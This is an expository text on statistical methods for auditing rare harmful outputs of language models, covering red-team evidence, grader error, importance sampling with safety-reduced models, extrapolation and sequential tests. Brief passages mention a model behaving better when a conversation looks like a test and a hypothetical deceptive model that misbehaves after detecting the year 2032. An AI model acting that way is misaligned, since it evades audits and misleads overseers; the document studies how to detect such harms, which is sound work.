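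If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, its failure provides no evidence. Even with q₀ at 0.85, five failed campaigns in a row provide only 2.92 bits. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a red team's failure is evidence of safety.

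These rates are illustrative, and a real audit would have to measure them. To measure q₁, the auditor must run the same campaign on a positive control, a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

Measuring q₁ and q₀ also takes many campaigns. Suppose a red team succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against the unsafe control and in one of ten against the safe one. The one-sided 95% lower limit for q₁ is then 0.61, and the upper limit for q₀ is 0.39. At these limits, a failed campaign against the audited model provides 0.62 bits instead of 3.17. It provides even less if the audited model, unlike the control, behaves better whenever a conversation looks like a test.

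### When the grader is wrong

A grader can miss harmful responses and can flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity s is the fraction of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the fraction of harmless responses that it flags. The rate that the auditor observes is

observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

If harm is rare, most of the grader's flags are false positives. Suppose a model causes harm in 0.1% of responses, and the grader catches all of it but has a false-positive rate of 1%. The grader flags about 1.1% of responses, and ten out of every eleven flags are false. It would flag 1% of responses from a model that never causes harm. An auditor who knows the false-positive rate exactly needs about 112,000 responses to tell these two models apart. If the auditor assumes the rate is 1% but it is really 1.1%, the harmless model will be flagged about as often as the auditor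 expects for the harmful one.

With the same grader, a perfectly harmless model would also usually fail a zero-failure test, since it would get through 299 responses without a flag only 5% of the time. Here the fix takes little work, because people can recheck the three or so responses that the grader flags.

Rechecking flagged responses doesn't find the harmful ones that the grader missed. If the grader catches 80% of harmful responses, a sample with no flags only puts an upper bound on 0.8p, where p is the true rate of harmful responses, so the bound on p itself is a quarter higher. The 299 unflagged responses then support a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%, and certifying 1% takes 373 unflagged responses.

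Grading by another model is now routine. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior. A grader with a 1% false-positive rate for each kind would flag about 41 sessions per kind even if Claude never misled anyone.

A grader's repeated judgments of the same item also form a cluster, so taking a vote among them helps less than a vote among independent judgments would. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models, with ten gradings of each item. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their benchmark, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten gradings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More repetitions would not have raised this above two.

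A grader's sensitivity also varies with the kind of harm. In *The Granularity Gap*, the grader scored each response for severity and also gave a pass-or-fail verdict. It failed 96% of the responses it scored as severe, but only 6% of those it scored as moderate. The verdict recorded whether the model had carried out the request, and a model can flatter a user while declining. Four graders who scored a sample of these responses also disagreed most about the moderate ones. An auditor who measures sensitivity on blatant examples will probably overestimate it for borderline cases.

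### Correcting the count with human labels

If the auditor knows s and f, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to model graders. People label a calibration set of responses, and the auditor estimates s and f by comparing the grader's labels with theirs. Because these are estimates, they add uncertainty of their own. If o is the observed rate among n graded responses, and people have labelled a harmless and b harmful responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

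[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/a + p² s(1 − s)/b] / (s − f)².

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that was right on 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. The 95% intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while intervals corrected for the grader's errors contained it about 95% of the time.

For rare harms, the added uncertainty can be larger than the rate itself. Suppose the true harm rate is 1%, s is 80%, f is 1%, and the grader labels 10,000 responses. With human labels for 500 harmless and 100 harmful responses, the standard error is 0.58 percentage points, or a 95% margin of about ±1.1 points. Grading a million more responses would hardly reduce the standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating f on 500 harmless responses. Ignoring the grader and having people label 600 randomly chosen responses would have given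 a standard error of 0.41 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when a grader is worth using, assuming that grading is free and only human labels are limited. If the grader is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, their condition implies that it must make mistakes less often than the model causes harm. At a harm rate of 1%, it must be right about 99% of the time, and at 0.1%, about 99.9% of the time. The condition is much easier to meet when the rate is near 50%. Even so, none of the seven graders they tested met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, although the strongest came close. A small model did meet it on an easier benchmark.

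A certification test can account for this uncertainty. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit α on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate, f + (s − f)α, and then lower it to allow for sampling error in both the graded and the human-labelled responses. In the example above, a 1% limit becomes 1.79%, and allowing for sampling error lowers it to about 1.03%. A model that never causes harm would still have about 1% of its responses flagged, so it would pass only about half the time. Feng and colleagues prove that the test limits false certification, but their proof relies on normal approximations, which they warn may be inaccurate for rare failures.

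Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the grader's average over all responses and adds the average difference between human and grader labels in the calibration set. It often gives tighter results than the tests of Feng and colleagues. However, Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if harm is more or less common in the calibration set than in the audit. This is likely for rare harms. At a rate of 0.1%, a random calibration set of 1,000 responses would contain about one harmful response, so an auditor will want to add more. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works with these added responses, provided the grader catches the same fraction of harm in both sets.

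Even that condition can fail when the auditor moves from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same model grade two others on biology questions. The value of s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one model's calibration for both could reverse the comparison and produce a confidence interval that favored the wrong model. The error grows in proportion to 1/(s − f), so it is larger with a weak grader. It is safer to collect human labels for every model under audit.

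Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that if the grader's scores influence which responses people check, a plain average of the human labels can stay biased however many there are. Weighting each label by the inverse of its probability of selection corrects this. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 responses. People check all 200 and find 150 harmful, then check a random 98 of the other 9,800 and find one harmful. Because they checked 1 in 100 of the unflagged responses, that one counts as 100, and the estimated harm rate is 250 in 10,000, or 2.5%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1.5% to 6.9%, because the estimate for the 9,800 unflagged responses depends on a single harmful case.

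### What developers report

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each category of harm. Developers would define a trial, count trials and harmful results in that unit, and report how many responses they drew per prompt and how strongly those responses were correlated. For campaigns, they would also report q₁, q₀ and the control model. Kaur asks for both an exact Clopper-Pearson bound on the actual counts and a bound from a model of the clustering. The effective sample size shouldn't be used in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

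None of the nine developer documents that Kaur reviewed gives the information about clustering needed to interpret its harm rates. The documents date from 2023 to 2025 and cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so they do not show what developers publish now. The template also has no fields for the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate, or for the number of human labels behind them. For campaigns, measuring q₁ and q₀ with the same grader would account for the grader's mistakes, but a harm rate from a fixed set of prompts needs those figures separately.

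## How can a harm rate be estimated when sampling almost never shows the harm?

Plain sampling measures a rare harm badly because nearly every response is harmless, and the precision of the estimate depends on the few that are not. For n independent draws and a harm rate of p, dividing the standard deviation of the observed rate by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about

1/√(np).

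Estimating a harm rate p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 harmful responses, however rare they are. Since n sampled responses include np harmful ones on average, this requires a million samples at a harm rate of one in 10,000 and 100 billion at one in a billion. Even at the lower rate, a service that answered two billion prompts a day would produce about two harmful responses daily.

### Importance sampling

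Importance sampling draws responses from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which harm is common, and then corrects for the switch. Let P(y) be the probability that the audited model gives response y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The auditor draws n responses from Q and computes

estimate = (1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ).

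The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the weight of a response. If the proposal gives a harmful response 1,000 times as often as the model does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a harmful response.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn is exactly p. To see this, multiply each possible contribution by its probability under Q and add them up:

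Σ Q(y) h(y) P(y)/Q(y) = Σ P(y) h(y) = p.

Q cancels, provided that it gives some probability to every harmful response the model can produce.

The ideal proposal is Q*(y) = P(y)h(y)/p. It produces only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown p, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of any other proposal into two parts. If the proposal's own harm rate is p_Q, the square of the relative error is

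(1/n) × [(1 − p_Q)/p_Q + D/p_Q].

The first part is small if the proposal often produces harm. In the second part, D (a chi-square divergence) measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different harmful responses. D is zero if the proposal raises them all by the same factor.

### A small example

Suppose a model's reply to a certain prompt starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.998, and with "Sure" or "Hypothetically" with probability 0.001 each. After "Sorry" it refuses, after "Sure" it gives harmful content 10% of the time, and after "Hypothetically" it does so 30% of the time. The table shows the product of the probabilities along each route, for the model and for two possible proposals.

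| Route to harm | Model | Balanced proposal | Lopsided proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", then harmful content | 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| "Hypothetically", then harmful content | 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003 |
| Harm rate | 0.0004 | 0.4 | about 0.45 |

With the balanced proposal, a harmful response has a weight of 0.001 by either route. About 40% of the draws are harmful, so the estimate is close to 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, the true rate. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes 150 responses, compared with about 250,000 for plain sampling.

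The lopsided proposal produces harm slightly more often, but it almost never samples harmful responses that start with "Hypothetically", which account for three quarters of the model's harm. Each of these has a weight of 10, while a harmful response that starts with "Sure" has a weight of about 0.0002. In 500 draws, there is a 98.5% chance that no harmful "Hypothetically" response appears, and the estimate is then about 0.0001, a quarter of the true rate. If one does appear, the estimate jumps to about 0.02, which is 50 times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, because its expected value is exactly 0.0004, but getting the relative error down to 10% would take about 1.9 million draws, over seven times as many as plain sampling.

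### Altered models as proposals

The proposal is usually an altered copy of the audited model. Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. A stronger shift produces more harm but also makes the importance weights more uneven, so they blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or return to the original after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the prompts to find the settings that come closest to the ideal proposal, then apply them to every prompt.

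The researchers tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment, which had exposed hidden failures in every model, not only Llama-3.1-8B. In that experiment, drawing 10,000 random responses per request instead of one response built from the most probable tokens raised the share of requests with at least one harmful response from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Importance sampling generally matched the harm rates from the 10,000 draws with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

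The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. If one of 10,000 sampled responses is harmful, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so plain sampling gives only a rough check. Angell and colleagues also left out the requests for which plain sampling found no harm. Some of their estimates are far below any rate they could check by plain sampling, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to Phi-4.

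They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the harm rate. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase it was 19%. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 draws per wording from Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful response for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases. A precise harm rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for other wordings of the same request.

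Importance sampling doesn't correct the grader's mistakes, and it can magnify the effect of a single one. In the small example, a refusal has a weight of about 4 under the balanced proposal. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal among 150 responses, the estimate rises by about 0.027, nearly 70 times the true harm rate. On average, the estimate equals the rate at which the grader would flag the original model's responses, including false positives. Before trusting a very low or surprisingly high estimate, an auditor should have people check the flagged responses with the largest weights.

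### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need some harmful responses to tune their proposal, and these are hard to find if harm is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), using a signal that is informative even when no harm has occurred. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and the training procedure continually adjusts this penalty based on how uneven the importance weights are.

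They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most of the 319 events in the study were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, rather than a harm. The researchers could estimate the true probabilities of such events without waiting for them to happen. At every step of an ordinary sample, the model computes the probability that the target token comes next. Adding these probabilities until the token appears or the text ends, then averaging the sums over many samples, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Even for the rarest events, the relative standard error of this estimate was about 1%.

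Yang and colleagues tested the method on 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, using events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. About 1,100 draws from the trained proposal put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while plain sampling would need about 92 million. Training the proposal took another 38,400 samples per event. Even counting the computing time for both training and sampling, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at every level of accuracy they plotted for these events.

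The gain was much smaller for events made of several tokens, reaching 35-fold for three tokens that had to appear in a set order and 11-fold for three in any order. For the most common of these events, training took far more computation than it saved.

Estimating the rate of a real harm would be even harder than in the single-token tests, where the training signal was the probability of the token that defined the event. No such formula exists for "gives dangerous advice". Yang and colleagues suggest basing the signal on a step that every failure of a certain kind must include, such as the delete command when an agent destroys important data. The signal can also reward some harmless behavior, which only wastes samples, but if it leaves out a way of failing, the proposal can become as lopsided as the one in the small example.

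### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A less safe variant can also help without reweighting. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model's token scores with those of a variant that rarely refuses, in varying proportions. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at proportions where compliance is common, then extrapolate to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share of the blend grows, so if the rate drops from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over three equally spaced blends, the next should give about 0.01%.

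On Qwen 3 4B, another small model, this took up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling and did better than importance sampling. But the test measured only how well each method separated requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 draws from those it never complied with. A method can sort requests well and still get the rates wrong by a constant factor. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation. A model with a separate way of failing that appears only near the original settings would not follow it.

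### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Each estimate so far concerns a single prompt. A deployed model receives many more prompts than any auditor can test, and the worst of them will probably produce harm more often than any prompt in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how much more often, using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

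Their method starts with the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behavior. Call this e. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e), which rises as e rises. For many kinds of distribution, the probability S(ψ) that a random prompt scores above ψ eventually follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. This implies that −log e for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a harm probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10% for the worst in 100,000. Small errors in a few extreme prompts carry through to the forecast. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had measured 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for the worst in 100,000 would be about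 1%.

The researchers tried this on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer rather than of any harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over all the test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

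Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set, and they drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. They say the method should extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. That is plausible if the line stays straight, but the ten highest scores in a small test set can't show whether it does, because a rare type of prompt missing from that set could have a different distribution of high scores.

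Angell and colleagues combine their estimates for single prompts more simply. If a fraction F of prompts have harm rates of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the results for the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the new prompts were rewordings of requests they had already tested. The calculation also assigns zero probability to a prompt worse than the worst one tested, which is why Jones and colleagues need a fitted curve.

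### Random prompts and fixed outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a random prompt makes a model choose a particular next token. The model always takes its most probable next token, so all the randomness is in the prompt. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

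One approach applies importance sampling to the prompts. It searches for prompts that trigger the target behavior and weights them by how likely they were to arise. Another approach runs ordinary prompts through the model, records its internal activations, and extrapolates from these to activations that would produce the target behavior. One version splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so n prompts provide n² combinations. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is not generally true.

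Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but it fails if the search never finds a prompt that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with the hash function SHA-256. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input matches a certain pattern, no known search finds such an input faster than guessing. Someone who can read the model's workings might still estimate the probability from the length of the pattern. For this reason, Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that examining a model's internals is more promising than only testing its behavior. His example is a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. For now, this is an argument about where research should go, since importance sampling was more accurate when the methods were compared.

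### How to score an estimator

Which method looks best depends on how researchers score errors. Squared relative error is 81 for an estimate ten times too high, but only 1 for an estimate of zero. An estimator that always returns zero can therefore appear better than one that is sometimes ten times too high, although zero is the most dangerous answer in a safety audit. Yang and colleagues avoid this by measuring error as the number of factors of ten between the estimate and the true rate, which makes the error infinite for an estimate of zero. They report the error that 95% of estimates stay within.

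Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examine the score that Wu and Hilton used, the Itakura–Saito loss. If q is the true probability and e the estimate, the loss is

q/e − ln(q/e) − 1.

The Itakura-Saito loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more heavily suits a safety audit, but the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by first adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

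A new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. This method had less bias overall than the recombination method, and it usually performed better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The recombination method tends to overestimate, and it performed better when underestimates counted much more. A developer choosing between them therefore has to decide first how much worse it would be to underestimate the harm rate than to overestimate it.

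The true values in this comparison were uncertain because Wu and Hilton estimated them by running about 4.3 billion random prompts through each model. An output with a probability of one in a billion would appear around four times in that sample, and the formula 1/√(np) gives a relative error of 48%.

### Why an estimate is not an upper bound

None of these methods can certify that a harm rate is low. With the lopsided proposal in the small example, an auditor who drew 500 responses would usually find about 225 harmful ones, all with the same weight. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.00009 to 0.00011, well below the true rate of 0.0004. If the missing route had caused 99% of the harm instead of three quarters, the estimate would be 100 times too low and the data would look the same.

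Standard diagnostics don't reveal this, because they use only the responses the auditor has seen. The effective sample size, for example, measures how even the observed weights are, and here it would be perfect among the harmful responses. Yang and colleagues use it to guide training but warn that it cannot certify that the proposal covers failures the proposal has never produced. Parulekar and Liu likewise describe their results as diagnostic estimates rather than certified bounds.

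A certified upper bound would need a proven cap on the weights. If no harmful response could have a weight above W, the model's harm rate would be at most W times the proposal's harm rate, which the auditor could bound with the Clopper-Pearson method. But the cap has to hold even for harmful responses that nobody has seen. Blending the altered model with the original provides such a cap, but it is usually too large to be useful. With an even blend at every token, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so the cap for a response of 100 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

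The auditor could instead draw half of the responses entirely from the original model and half from the altered one. This caps the weights at 2, but a kind of harm that the altered model never produces then appears only half as often as in plain sampling. Ruling it out takes twice as many responses, so the earlier limit of about 1/p samples still applies.

An importance-sampling estimate does give a guaranteed lower limit on the true harm rate, p. The estimate is never negative and its average is p, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times p. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is more than a twentieth of the estimate, even if the proposal is lopsided, as long as the weights are exact and the grader is right. This means a single high estimate can show that a model is too dangerous. Because the guarantee sets no upper limit, a low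 estimate can't show that the model is safe, and an auditor who needs an upper limit still has to draw plain samples and report the bound they support alongside the estimate.

### What access each method needs

| Method | What varies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | The model's weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | The model's weights, and a training signal related to the harm |
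| Pernice and Aranguri | Responses to one prompt | Token scores from the model and from a less safe variant |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Probabilities of chosen outputs, or many responses to each prompt |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Prompts, with one fixed output each | The model's weights, and the exact probability of each prompt |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompts, with one fixed output each | The model's internal activations |

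Importance sampling over responses also requires the exact probabilities that the deployed system uses. If a company adds a filter or changes the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, weights computed from the bare model no longer match the deployed system.

A developer can meet all of these requirements for its own models. An outside auditor who just sends prompts and reads responses can use only the version of Jones and colleagues' method that relies on repeated sampling. They tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku with at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted when the worst prompt's harm rate would exceed 50%. This took at least a million responses for each substance, and most prompts with harm rates well below 1% would still produce no harmful responses.

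## Can an audit stop early or be checked as it runs?

The zero-failure test fixes the number of responses in advance. An auditor who pays for every response would rather stop as soon as the answer is clear, and an auditor monitoring a deployed model has no natural stopping point. Both can check the results as they arrive if they use a test designed for that.

### What repeated looks do to a fixed-size test

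Suppose an auditor draws 299 responses to certify a 1% limit and finds one harmful. The model fails, but a test that allows one harmful response takes 473 responses, so the auditor draws 174 more. If the model fails again, the auditor extends the sample to 628 responses, which allows two harmful ones. Each of these tests alone passes a model with a 1% harm rate about 5% of the time, but an auditor who runs them in succession passes it 7.6% of the time by the second test and 9.3% by the third. If the auditor keeps extending the sample indefinitely, a model with that harm rate is certain to pass eventually.

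Optional stopping means deciding when to end a study based on the results so far. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, simulated studies of two groups that did not differ. Checking each study 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced false positives in 37.6% of studies. An anytime-valid test, which keeps its error guarantee however often the data are checked, produced false positives in 2.2%.

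Medical trials often plan a few looks at the data and set a stricter threshold for each. For example, a trial can stop halfway if the p-value is below about 0.005 and otherwise use a threshold of about 0.048 at the end. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, provided the data are tested only at the planned looks.

### Auditing as a bet

An auditor can get the same protection for unplanned looks by betting against the hypothesis "the harm rate is at least 1%". The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and chooses an alternative, here a harm rate of 0.1%. Each response then multiplies the stake by its probability under the alternative, divided by its probability at the 1% limit:

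- a clean response multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091
- a harmful response multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

If the true harm rate is p, the average multiplier is

(1 − p) × 0.999/0.99 + p × 0.1.

At p = 1% this is 0.999 + 0.001 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher rate the average is below 1, and the auditor loses money on average. If the hypothesis is true, then, the auditor is unlikely to get rich. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, makes this exact:

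P(the stake ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

The auditor can check the stake after every response and pass the model once the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever passing a model that should fail. For such a model, the stake is never negative and its average across audits is at most 1, even when the auditor stops betting at 20. If more than 5% of audits reached 20, those audits alone would push the average above 1. Statisticians call such a stake an e-value, meaning a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true.

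With no harmful responses, the stake reaches 20 after ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) responses, which rounds up to 332. Each harmful response divides the stake by ten, and it takes about 254 harmless responses to recover.

| Harmful responses | Total needed, size fixed in advance | Total needed, betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

The fixed-size auditor must choose a row before starting, while the betting auditor can move down the table as failures appear. In exchange, the betting auditor needs 33 extra responses if all are clean, and more if some are harmful. The zero-failure test is itself an extreme bet, with an alternative failure rate of exactly zero. Each clean response then multiplies the stake by 1/0.99, so 299 clean responses are enough, but a single harmful response reduces the stake to zero.

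The alternative affects how quickly good models pass, but not the 5% guarantee. With 0.1% as the alternative, the stake tends to shrink for any model with a harm rate above 0.39%, and a model at 0.5% has only about an even chance of ever passing. An alternative of 0.5% works better for that model, but then even a model that produces no harmful responses needs 595 responses to pass. An auditor who doesn't know what harm rate to expect can put half the stake on each alternative. The combined bet is still fair, a model that produces no harmful responses passes after 387 responses, and every model with a harm rate below 0.72% eventually passes.

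The bet is fair only if the next response has at least a 1% chance of being harmful whatever came before, and reusing prompts can break this condition. Suppose that 1% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. An auditor who draws 25 responses to each prompt reaches 332 responses on the 14th prompt. There is an 87% chance that all 14 prompts are harmless, so the model would pass 87% of the time instead of 5%. One remedy is to use a new prompt for each bet and bet on only one response to it.

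### Wald's test and the expected saving

An auditor using the bet described so far can pass a model but never fail one. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, adds a lower threshold. It compares two specific rates, here 1% and 0.1%, and multiplies the stake in the same way. The auditor passes the model if the stake rises to 20 and fails it if the stake falls to 1/20. (Wald's own formula gives nearly the same thresholds, 19 and 1/19.) Ville's inequality, applied in each direction, limits the probability of each kind of wrong verdict to at most 5% at these two rates.

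The model never fails on its first harmful response. It fails on the second if it has given at most 177 clean responses by then, and on the third if it has given at most 432.

A fixed-size test with similar error rates uses 628 responses and allows two harmful ones. It can also stop early, because the model fails as soon as a third harmful response appears. The table compares the approximate average number of responses that the two tests need.

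| True harm rate | Fixed-size test, stopped at a third failure | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 620 | 420 |
| 0.4% | 520 | 550 |
| 1% | 290 | 250 |
| 5% | 60 | 40 |

Wald's test saves about a third of the responses when the model is clearly good or clearly bad. For a model in between, the stake has no clear trend. At a true rate of 0.4%, Wald's test takes slightly longer on average, and about 15% of audits are still undecided after 840 responses. An auditor with a limited budget should decide beforehand what happens if the money runs out before the test reaches a decision.

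*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) approximates the length of a betting test as ln(1/δ)/g draws, where g is the average growth per draw in the logarithm of the stake. With the 0.1% alternative, g is 0.0067 for a model whose true harm rate is 0.1%, so the model passes after about 445 responses on average.

Early stopping also distorts the observed harm rate, though the verdict remains valid. If Wald's test fails a model on its second harmful response, the observed rate is at least 2 in 179, or 1.1%, even if the true rate is lower. The auditor should report an interval that allows for early stopping.

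### Intervals that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence gives an interval at each sample size, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain the true value. The auditor can therefore stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns evaluating explanations of how models work internally, describes a simple way to build one. It divides the error probability among all possible looks, giving the nth look a share of

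δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

These shares add up to δ even over infinitely many looks. The interval after n responses is the observed average plus or minus √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). With δ at 5%, this is ±9.5 percentage points after 1,000 responses, compared with ±4.3 for the same kind of bound used only once, at that point.

This method is impractical for rare harms because its confidence interval is wide enough for outcomes that vary as much as fair coin tosses. Even if none were harmful, it would take about 139,000 responses to bring the upper limit on the harm rate down to 1%.

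Betting gives much tighter limits. The auditor runs a separate bet against each candidate harm rate and rules out the rates for which the stake has reached 20. If each bet uses a tenth of the candidate rate as its alternative, the upper limit after n clean responses is about 3.3/n, slightly above the rule of three's 3/n, and it holds at every n.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses this approach to measure a model's average performance on a pool of test questions. It samples more heavily from questions where a cheaper predictor is likely to be wrong, then corrects for the uneven sampling. It reached its target precision after evaluating 54–62% fewer questions than the comparison methods. To extend the result from the pool to the population it came from, CELEUS adds a margin that depends on the size of the whole pool. For a pool of 10,000 questions and a 2.5% share of the error probability, the margin is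 about 1.5 percentage points, which is acceptable for measuring accuracy but too wide to certify a harm rate below 1%.

### Watching for a change in behavior

An auditor may also want to know whether a model still behaves as it did when it was approved. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turn this into a bet that the auditor can place through an ordinary interface. Each prompt goes to both the approved model and the current one, and a program scores both responses, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier responses, assigns a number φ to each score so as to separate the two models. The stake is then multiplied by

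[1 + φ(approved model's score) − φ(current model's score)] / e^ε,

where ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. The distance between the models is the largest average difference in φ that any network of the permitted kind could find. If this is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality therefore limits false alarms, even though the network keeps learning during the audit.

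Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models, saving ten altered versions of each. With ε set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, using up to 4,000 prompts, the test gave one false alarm in 72 runs, while a conventional test repeated after every batch gave four. These counts are too small to measure the difference precisely, but they fit the theory.

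The test was applied to five versions of Llama 3 that had received further training on unrelated tasks. It detected all five with the tolerance ε set to 0.0038, the estimated distance produced by changing the original model's sampling settings. In a translation audit, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a specialized multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

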